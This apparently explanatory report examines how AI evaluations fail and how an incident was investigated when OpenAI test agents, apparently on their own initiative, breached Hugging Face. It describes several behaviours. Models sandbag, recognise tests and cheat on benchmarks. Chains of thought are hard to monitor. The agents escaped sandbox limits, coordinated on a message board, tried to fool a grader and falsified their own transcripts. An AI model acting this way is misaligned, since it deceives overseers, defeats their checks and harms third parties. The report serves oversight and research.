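Most tests rely on the assumption that the model tries to do its task and would behave the same way outside the test. Recent models sometimes break both parts of this assumption. Researchers have observed models recognising tests, underperforming on purpose, cheating, and writing chains of thought that leave out what drove their behaviour. Researchers also fear that a model could hide a dangerous ability from its developer without being prompted to and without leaving a trace, but they have not yet found one that does.

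### How much a low score proves

Suppose a developer thinks a new model is equally likely to be capable or incapable of a dangerous task. An incapable model scores low on a test of that task 95% of the time, and a capable one that tries scores low 5% of the time. Out of 100 models of each kind, 95 incapable and 5 capable ones would score low if the capable ones tried, so a low score would leave a 5% chance that the model is capable.

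Now suppose capable models underperform on purpose 30% of the time. Of the 100 capable models, 30 score low on purpose, and 3.5 of the other 70 score low by bad luck. The low scorers are 95 incapable models and 33.5 capable ones, so the chance that a low-scoring model is capable rises to 26%.

| Result | Chance the model is capable, if capable models always try | Chance if they underperform on purpose 30% of the time |
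|---|---|---|
| One low score | 5% | 26% |
| Two low scores | 0.3% | 25% |
| One high score | 95% | 93% |

A second test barely helps in the last column because I assume that a model that hides its ability once will hide it again. A high score is almost as informative as before, since a model can't easily fake an ability it lacks. Sandbagging is therefore mainly a problem for claims that a model is not dangerous, such as OpenAI's conclusion, based on low scores, that Astra falls short of Critical for biology.

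The 30% is invented, and the answer depends heavily on it. At 3%, a low score would leave a chance of less than 8%.

### Can testers catch a model that underperforms?

OpenAI has measured deliberate underperformance in an artificial setting. Its researchers let o3, a model from 2025, discover that a high score would have an unwelcome consequence, such as the company removing the ability and not deploying the model. According to OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), the finished model deliberately scored low in 10.8% of attempts, up from 1.7% at an earlier stage of training. At the 10.8% rate, a low score in the example would leave a 14% chance that the model is capable. But the scenario gave o3 a reason to score low, which ordinary tests don't.

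Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied whether testers could detect sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test, in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The password let the researchers confirm that the models still had the ability. A second team, which didn't know which models were which, spent up to 160 person-hours investigating them. It correctly identified one of the two sandbagging models, but missed the other and wrongly flagged all three normal models.

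The second team then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. It classified two of five correctly, still slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

Training worked much better as a way to get an accurate score. After the testers trained a sandbagging model on a single correct answer from the test, it performed at its full ability. Some models that weren't sandbagging improved too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. That may not matter to a developer that only needs to know what the model can do.

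Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training for now, but warn that models with a password may be easier to fix than models that underperform without having been deliberately trained to. Their tests also had clear right answers. Training on answers from other tests didn't work, so testers need a correct example of the dangerous task itself. For a new biological weapon, that example would be hard to write and unsafe to keep.

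### What happens when a model recognises a test?

Models are getting better at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models records of 413 test conversations and 333 real ones, and asked which were which. Given one of each, the weakest models would rank the test as more test-like about 76% of the time and the best, Opus 4.6, 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

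*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. The research firm Neo Research found evaluation awareness in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026).

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted. Researchers usually measure unprompted recognition by counting how often a model mentions the test in its chain of thought. This gives a lower bound, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

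In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, described one experimental part of o3's training. During it, the rate at which o3 said it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The rise came before any safety training, while o3 was learning to solve hard problems. The rate stayed at zero on capability tests, which is somewhat reassuring for dangerous capability evaluations, although o3 reasoned more about how it would be graded on both kinds of test.

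Awareness of being tested doesn't always make a model look safer. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six OpenAI models behaved in a safety test and in similar real work. The test measured whether an agent respected warnings it came across. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

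The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to have mattered most. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% when they took it for a test of resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they mistook the warning for the attack. Hsu and Arnesen found that telling models only that they faced a test didn't change the models' behaviour significantly, while telling them the right or wrong purpose moved the results in opposite directions. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

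Other evidence does suggest that awareness of being tested can hide a model's bad behaviour. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn described an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed some of Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned less often that it was being tested, and it misbehaved more.

When Apollo tested Astra in a simulated research task, the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest, so Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. AISI raised the opposite possibility, that Astra attacked targets in simulations only when it realised they weren't real.

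Developers can make tests more realistic by replaying real conversations. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes taking recent conversations, removing identifying details, and having the new model write the next reply. OpenAI did this with 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks before it released Astra. Astra still mentioned an evaluation in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. One reason may be that another model has to make up the output of the agent's tools, and a capable agent can notice inconsistencies. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats realism as something the company has to improve for every generation of models, since a setting that fools one model may not fool the next.

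### How cheating spoils a score

Cheating can make a capability score almost meaningless. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, the length of software task that the model completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

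Suppose a model faces ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its score depends on what the testers do with the five:

| Treatment of cheating | Score in the example | METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 3 of 10 | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 3 of 5 | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
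| Count it as success | 8 of 10 | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR's standard method treats cheating as failure. This gives an estimate of 11.3 hours, which puts GPT-5.6 about level with Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The estimate may be too low, since the model might have been able to solve the tasks it cheated on honestly. Counting cheating as success would overstate the model's ability to do long software projects, but finding loopholes in a test is also some evidence of hacking skill.

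METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Instead, it used OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models and could not fully automate AI research. This is a reasonable fallback, but a trend is least useful for detecting a model that departs from it.

METR found it reassuring that the misbehaviour was open. OpenAI had noticed and reported problems such as cheating and concealment, so METR thought it would probably notice worse ones. METR would worry more if a future model misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

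### Can testers rely on the chain of thought?

The chain of thought is especially useful for detecting sandbagging. When a model gets a chemistry question wrong, its reasoning may be the only evidence testers have of whether it did so on purpose, whereas an action such as deleting a database is visible whatever the model wrote beforehand.

OpenAI's researchers have long known that this evidence might not last. A 2025 paper co-written by several of them called the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" check, as Gizmodo noted. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to write down incriminating information and has more control over what it writes. In one set of tests, OpenAI asked models to follow arbitrary rules in their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. Among chains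 of thought of similar length, Astra followed the rules 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%.

Astra's reasoning can also mislead a reader when nobody has told it to hide anything. In some tests with health questions, OpenAI changed the prompt in a controlled way that shifted Astra's answers. Astra's chain of thought gave what looked like an independent reason for the answer, so a monitor couldn't easily detect the prompt's influence. OpenAI doesn't treat this as proof of deliberate concealment. Much of the overall decline in what monitors could detect came from Astra writing less, and the decline was smaller when it reasoned at length.

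The more alarming results come mostly from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors. In those tests, Astra could underperform without being detected and sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could conceal complex reasoning inside unrelated text, so tasks that require a lot of written reasoning should be harder to hide. In one set of tests, a sensitive monitor that also saw Astra's actions caught nearly all the sabotage. These results show what Astra can do when instructed. In OpenAI's other tests, it broke security and safety restrictions less often than its predecessor.

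Outside experts are more worried about later models. Astra uses looped transformers, a design that runs information through the same layers repeatedly, so a model can do more computation before it writes anything. OpenAI is fairly sure the design didn't cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning. But several experts told Fortune (2026) that other companies might copy the technique and extend it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry-wide standard.

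### When a model judges the evidence

Developers also use models to analyse evidence. Claude summarises conversations so that Anthropic's staff can look for misuse, and it grades the skill of banned hackers. A suspect can try to manipulate the analysis by planting instructions in a conversation, as in the attack on the copy of Clio.

OpenAI relied on its own models for much of its assessment of Astra. One model simulated the tool replies in the replayed coding tasks, another judged how realistic the replays looked, and a monitor rated the severity of any misbehaviour. The monitor flagged severe misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's tasks, 53% fewer than the 73 it flagged for GPT-5.6 Sol.

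The comparison is fair only if the monitor catches the same share of each model's severe actions. If it caught 90% of GPT-5.6 Sol's but only 42% of Astra's, the true number would be about 81 for each. A difference that large may be unlikely, because severe actions are often visible without the chain of thought. But Astra's reasoning is harder to read, which could account for part of the fall.

A model might also favour models from its own family. Li and colleagues found little sign of this when models judged whether real conversations were tests. The models gave conversations from their own family an average test score of 0.498 out of 1, and those from other families 0.521. But a model has no obvious stake in that question. If a developer asked its model how much of the company's research the model now does, the model might know that its answer could determine whether stricter protections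 apply.

Models are more trustworthy as analysts when people can check their findings. According to Infobae, OpenAI gives AI agents a lot of computing power to search for failures in other models, and the agents have found models that fabricated records without telling the user. A person can confirm this by opening the records, but a report of no problems is harder to confirm.

### What independent checks leave uncovered

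People can check a monitor by reading a random sample of what it didn't flag, which works well for finding common mistakes but poorly for finding rare, serious ones. Suppose reviewers read 300 of Astra's unflagged coding tasks and find nothing severe. Up to about 1% of the rest could still be severe, which is more than 500 tasks, compared with the 34 that the monitor flagged. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor missed no more than it caught, reviewers would have to read nearly 4,800 tasks without finding a severe one, which would take about 400 hours at five minutes each.

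Another company's model has less reason to favour the model it judges, but it may make the same mistakes. Li and colleagues gave models from three companies a set of real conversations, and every model rated those written by Opus 4.5 as looking the most like real use. A second opinion from a competitor's model would therefore have repeated the error. A developer might also hesitate to send users' conversations or an unreleased model's reasoning to a competitor.

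Researchers can examine a model's internal activations without relying on what it writes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models studied. This shows that these models represent the difference, but not that they act on it. In the sandbagging game, probes correctly raised suspicion about one model but also produced false alarms about models that were not sandbagging. Outsiders can rarely use this method on a commercial model because they need access to its internals.

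Outside evaluators don't have a product to sell, but they depend on the developer for time and access. Apollo had three days to test Astra, and only two of them allowed high-volume testing with a visible chain of thought. METR's confidentiality agreement required OpenAI to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Even with access, evaluators can't always get reliable results. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* mentions a case where an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model's outputs referred to being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

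Replaying real user conversations could help, but OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't get them because they are private. Outsiders therefore have to rely more on artificial tests, which models can often recognise, while the developer has the more realistic evidence.

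## How is an incident investigated when the model is the attacker?

In a misuse inquiry, investigators try to find the person behind an account, but when a model attacks something on its own initiative, there may be no such person. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. Investigators had to find out what the agents did, why they did it, and why OpenAI hadn't stopped them.

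OpenAI held most of the evidence about an attack by its own models, so unlike a developer that catches a criminal, it had a reason to present that evidence favourably. Hugging Face had already reported the break-in to law enforcement when OpenAI came forward, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, asked why nobody was charging OpenAI with a computer crime anyway, and compared the attack with the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped from the lab.

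These agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked, which gives investigators a record that human attackers rarely leave. But chains of thought can omit what drove a model's behaviour, so investigators still have to compare them with its actions.

### The signs that OpenAI missed

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. To measure their full ability, OpenAI switched off the classifiers that normally block such work. It ran the agents in isolated sandboxes with no direct internet access. But they could all download software from one shared internal service, and OpenAI later found that agents had been misusing this service since the spring.

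| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One left a note on the service asking other agents for a file, and the notes grew into a message board | No response at the time |
| 26 May | Some used the service to reach the internet | An internal team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Some scanned the research network, which set off a security alert | Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
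| 4 to 5 July | Heavy traffic from agents made the service crash | Responders found that agents had taken administrator control, shut the service down and rebuilt it |

Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet shortly after midnight UTC.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. A better detector would help only with the missed signs. On 27 June the alert worked and the responders correctly identified its cause, but they seem to have treated it as a test behaving oddly rather than as an intrusion. Even after the crash in July, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't realise how significant the agents' messages were.

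### How two companies found that they had the same case

The attack took place from 11 to 13 July. The agents ran code on 41 of the worker programs that process datasets on Hugging Face's live service, took credentials, and downloaded four private code repositories. The only customer content they reached was five datasets that appeared to be connected to the tests, according to the account in Schneier's post.

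Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion that an autonomous AI agent system carried out from start to finish. Hugging Face did not yet know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face's investigators eventually recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions from logs the agents had left on a code sandbox, according to an extract posted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

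Hugging Face used AI to analyse these records, but the safeguards on the leading commercial models blocked the material because it contained attack code. Hugging Face therefore used its own analysis agents, according to the security company Elastic. A victim without that expertise might have lost days. This is another problem caused by dual use, because an investigator and an attacker may need to submit the same code.

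The logs recorded what the attacker did but not who was behind it. Schneier points out that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis. A victim that guessed at the attacker's identity in those first days could have blamed a government for a test that went wrong.

OpenAI didn't know either, and on 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Two days later, one of OpenAI's security tools flagged unusual activity in its research systems. The investigation led to files that agents had stored in an account on an outside service, and on 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among those files.

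OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI then realised the two companies were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. These matches are much stronger evidence than a shared VPN or similar working hours, because hardly anyone else could have had the same stolen credentials and stored them in the same account. OpenAI announced that it was responsible on 21 July, ten days after the attack began.

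OpenAI was partly lucky to find the connection when it did, because the activity that set off the alert on 19 July had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Without that alert, OpenAI might not have investigated until Hugging Face followed up the server name.

OpenAI then had to contain the models without destroying evidence. It copied files before removing them, stopped the tests, and reported by 23 July that it had shut down the whole family of research models behind most of the attack. On 29 July it shut down another version it had since found running. It also encrypted the main model and barred its researchers from using it. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant nobody could rerun the model to see whether it would behave the same way if given a solvable task or a clearer warning.

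### What the investigators could see

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. On the same day, two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which describes what they learned during six days at OpenAI's offices.

| Investigator | Main evidence | Main weakness |
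|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | About 17,600 actions recovered from the agents' logs | Could not identify the model from its own evidence |
| OpenAI | Security logs, test records and chains of thought, including records of earlier training | Was investigating itself |
| METR and Redwood | About 1,300 transcripts with chains of thought, 1.2 million entries from the message board, and conversations with nine researchers | Depended on OpenAI for data, time and permission to publish |

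Most of the 1.2 million entries were fragments of files. Put together, they amounted to about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. Wijk and colleagues estimate that a few thousand more were among the entries they couldn't classify, which brings their total to more than 70,000. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Some of the 700 only did preparatory work, such as looking for Hugging Face credentials, and didn't get into the company's systems. About 95% of the agents ran on the unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

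OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. These turned out to cover only about 30% of the relevant activity. For the investigators' third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule and provided 1,196 transcripts that mentioned the message board, some of which the investigators already had.

To check whether the larger set was complete, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. They found the exact action for 93 messages and a likely author for six more, and concluded that they had a bit over 90% of the activity. With a sample of 100, the true share of messages they could trace to an exact action is probably between 86% and 97%.

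The investigators learned only from the larger set, after the first two visits, that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, so that the record of an action didn't match what the agent had done. They found this in about 7% of transcripts. The cases they found were small, obvious tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones.

OpenAI's findings seem to conflict with those of Wijk and colleagues. OpenAI found that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors use, but Wijk and colleagues found altered entries in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. Both could be right if OpenAI's monitors use a different record. Otherwise, OpenAI either missed some tampering or defined it more narrowly. An investigator needs at least one log that the agents cannot change.

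The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. Wijk and colleagues estimated them from moments when an agent had happened to check the time. When they tested this method on known times, the median error was about 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. An error that large could reverse the order of two events and make an agent that copied an idea appear to have invented it.

### Why did the agents attack Hugging Face?

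In the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues sampled, agents often wrote in their chains of thought that what they were doing was outside the task. One acknowledged this and then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This contradicts the suggestion in Fortune (2026) that the models might not even have considered their work cheating. Judging from Hugging Face's logs, the agents seemed fairly harmless in intent, and an employee who helped to write its analysis said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

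A few agents held back. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset because it considered this social engineering. But across all the transcripts, the investigators found only three to six cases where an agent considered alerting a human, and none where an agent alerted one.

The purpose of the agents' attack is harder to establish. OpenAI describes it as an attempt to cheat by finding solutions to the test, but Wijk and colleagues think it was mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored.

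In each ExploitGym task, an agent must use a particular flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Some tasks are impossible because the flaw can't be used that way. Agents on the message board soon worked out how to produce the hidden text without using the flaw. However, they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained this way, so they looked for clues at Hugging Face about how the scorer worked in order to fool it. Much of the attack was therefore an attempt to get past a check that OpenAI had not switched on. The agents could have passed by submitting the text.

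The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, based on their transcripts. It labelled 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. When limited to one main motive per agent, it labelled about 60 as interested in the scorer and about 30 in solutions or records. This supports the investigators' interpretation only weakly, because most agents had both motives, an old record might reveal the scoring as well as the answer, and the investigators didn't have time to check the classifications closely.

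OpenAI's response would have to depend on what the agents were trying to do. If they were only trying to find answers, keeping answers off public websites would remove much of the incentive to attack. If they were trying to deceive the scorer, they might attack any system that held information about it.

Impossible tasks probably contributed in either case. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. But the tasks can't be the whole explanation, because most people who face an impossible exam question don't break into an office for the answer.

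OpenAI found another part of the explanation in the research model's training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. The agent found a way to copy the original, and the training system rewarded it for doing so. OpenAI reviewed chains of thought and found that this kind of cheating became more common during the training that led to the research model. Outsiders have not confirmed this, because METR and Redwood's agreed scope did not include the origins of the behaviour.

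### How independent were the outside investigators?

OpenAI limited the investigation by Wijk and colleagues to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed seven questions with them, covering which models took part, what they did and why, and whether they hid it. The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs, as well as the agents' earlier activity in training and their later intrusion into OpenAI's systems. The outside report therefore provides good evidence about the agents but almost none about the decision to let the test continue on 27 June.

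OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations from the chains of thought to thirty. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

The investigators also faced pressure because METR needs good relationships with AI companies. They worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. A company that can refuse access has this influence even if it never makes a threat. The investigators are unusually open about this pressure and acknowledge that it influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

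The investigators couldn't have read such long transcripts in six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, search them and then checked selected passages. They found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with an innocent-looking description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators didn't catch the model lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had.

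OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its findings. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI updated its public account as it learned more, for instance by adding that agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services. He argues that such changes are a problem only when a company makes them silently. A dated correction lets readers see what the company knew at each point, which they need to judge whether it should have acted sooner.

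### How other incidents came to light

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and told the public before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. In other cases, the public has had to rely on the developer to disclose the incident.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. The earliest tests took place in April, at least three months before the public learned of them. OpenAI's disclosure took ten days, but OpenAI had help from a victim that was already investigating.

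News of an incident involving a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, took longer to reach those affected than news of the attack on Hugging Face. The access took place in June, OpenAI found out in August, and the Australian government heard on 10 September, at least 72 days after the access. Between 10 and 40 of those days came after OpenAI found out, depending on when in August that was. Better monitoring could have shortened the time before OpenAI found out, but only a quicker decision to tell the government could have shortened the time after that.

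AISI found such behaviour by counting it across a set of runs instead of waiting for a victim to complain, and recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Someone who read 20 of those runs at random would have had about a 15% chance of seeing none of the 10 that contained unsanctioned actions. The count also shows that the behaviour occurred in about 8% of the runs, a rate that can't be worked out from a report of a single break-in.

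The Decoder reports that METR called on AI companies to log incidents systematically and to investigate the most serious ones in depth, including how the model's motives arose in training. Ideally, independent researchers would conduct or at least review these investigations. METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies.

### What OpenAI changed

Before the attack, OpenAI monitored customers' use of its models more closely than some of its own internal use. Inside the company, it monitored chains of thought mainly when employees used models for coding. It monitored research tests less, even though they ran some of the most capable models with safeguards switched off. The agents in those tests also lacked the standing instructions and software that OpenAI gives to customers. When these were added in preliminary experiments after the attack, agents' tendency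 to break into systems outside their task fell to less than 1% of the original rate.

OpenAI is extending the monitoring to training and testing, and aims to cover every use in which a model has access to tools. It is also tightening network access, running risky code in more isolated environments, and building a way to stop all tests of a given kind at once. OpenAI claims its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about their plans, but OpenAI built the system knowing what to look for. Later models may also be harder to monitor, as Astra already is.

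The new rules for responding to alerts address the failure of 27 June more directly. The most serious alerts now reach staff at any hour, and those staff can end the experiment. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Previously, somebody had to make a case for stopping a test.

This rule will be hard to keep if there are many false alarms. Suppose OpenAI runs 50,000 agents a day and the monitor wrongly raises a serious alert about one in 1,000. Staff would receive 50 false alerts a day, which would take 25 hours to review at 30 minutes each. They might start to dismiss alerts quickly, or researchers might press for a less sensitive monitor.

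The rule also depends on who makes the decision. A manager who needs the test results to release a model on time has a reason to accept a weak explanation for an alert. OpenAI has promised to specify who can pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart. Its Safety Advisory Group and the board committee that oversees safety independently of management are unlikely to meet within half an hour, so the on-call staff need the authority to stop a test without the product team's permission. A restart should require approval from somebody who doesn't answer to that team. In July, OpenAI resumed cyber tests two days after it found that agents had taken over part of its research systems.

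## Who is told, and what does the law require?

A developer that discovers misuse, or an attack by its own model, has to decide whom to tell. If a gang is using a model to break into a hospital's computer systems, the hospital needs a warning within hours. Other developers need to know how the gang got past the model's safeguards, and a government office may be entitled to a formal report.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives these tasks separate names in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Warning the hospital and banning the gang are incident response, the urgent work of containing an incident and recovering from it. Telling other developers about the gang's jailbreak is information sharing, a continuing and mostly voluntary exchange that ideally begins before anyone is harmed. Sending the formal report is incident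 reporting, which usually goes one way, from a company to an authority, after an event that meets set criteria.

The Forum warns against merging information-sharing between companies with mandatory reporting to regulators, because companies would tell their rivals less about jailbreaks if doing so automatically created a duty to report them. It also warns that very short deadlines can produce unreliable reports, because important facts may emerge late. The falsified transcripts in the Hugging Face case did. Both warnings seem right, although the Forum's members would have to write these reports and so would benefit from narrow duties.

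### What developers tell each other

In March 2025 the Forum's members agreed to share three kinds of information, according to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*:

- flaws in models and their safeguards, such as jailbreaks
- threats, meaning attempts to manipulate models or get unauthorised access to them, along with the actors and technical traces involved
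- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or the ability to act without human control

Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI took part in the first stage. They can use the information they receive for nine safety and security purposes, including improving classifiers, designing evaluations and preparing for incidents. For example, a company that learns a rival's model is good at designing toxins could build a test for the same ability, but could not use the information to improve a drug-design product.

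Sharing jailbreaks matters because an attacker needs only one model that still has the flaw. Suppose the same jailbreak works on all six companies' models, and each company working alone would find it at a random time within 60 days. On average, the first company would find it after about 9 days and the last after about 51. If the first company tells the others, all six can start on a fix after about 9 days. Sharing helps less if each model has different flaws, or if the attacker can do the same work with an open-weight model.

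The Frontier Model Forum claims that the exchange has led to concrete improvements at its member companies. Its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* mentions collections of jailbreaks, better safety protocols, and guidance on biology and cyber requests that could be put to good or harmful use. Neither document gives the number of jailbreaks shared or an example of a safeguard that improved, so outsiders can't check the claim. The companies could publish how many warnings they exchanged, and how often the recipient found the same flaw in its own model, without describing any jailbreaks.

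Much of the misuse that investigators find falls outside the agreement. A dating scam, for example, doesn't fit easily into any of the three categories. Developers still warn each other about such cases, and a tip from OpenAI helped Anthropic find the Kenyan tweet writer. The first six participants didn't include xAI or any Chinese developer, but the Forum plans to invite other frontier companies and explore channels to governments.

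### What governments could add

Governments have evidence that no AI company can collect. Anthropic could read the grant application about the chikungunya virus, but it couldn't tell whether anyone at the military institute wanted a weapon. An intelligence agency might learn that from a defector without knowing that the virologists were using Claude.

Rebecca Hersman is a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which works to counter weapons of mass destruction. Her paper *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026) describes what AI developers and intelligence agencies could tell each other. Developers could share suspicious patterns of use, high-risk prompts and outputs, findings about their models' abilities, and signs that foreign actors are targeting them. Intelligence agencies could explain how real groups try to get weapons, so that developers could base their threat models,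 tests and classifiers on actual attackers.

Several obstacles stand in the way:

| Obstacle | Why it prevents sharing | Hersman's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Much of the intelligence is secret, and clearing company staff is slow and limited to US citizens | A small group of cleared experts, and less secret versions of reports for everyone else |
| Antitrust law | Competitors that pool information may appear to be colluding | A separate body that combines anonymised data |
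| Export controls | A finding that could help someone build a weapon may be illegal to pass on | Legal protection for approved sharing, possibly through new legislation |
| Liability | A company that reports a problem in good faith may face legal action over it | Protections like those in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 |

Under export controls, a developer that finds its model gives dangerous weapons advice could face civil or criminal penalties for sending the details to the wrong person, so its lawyers may decide it is safer to tell no one.

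### Why Anthropic withdrew Mythos 5 and Fable 5

In June 2026, a disagreement about a single jailbreak led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and gave the less restricted Mythos 5 to a few partners for cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards, and the US government learned of their report. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone.

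Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, complained that the order gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had offered only spoken evidence. It described the jailbreak as essentially a request to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that many less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. If Anthropic's tests are right, the jailbreak gave an attacker almost no uplift, although the company had a strong commercial reason to reach that conclusion.

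The government blamed Anthropic's conduct as well as its model. An unnamed senior official claimed in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that the company had been unwilling to address the problem and had lost the administration's trust.

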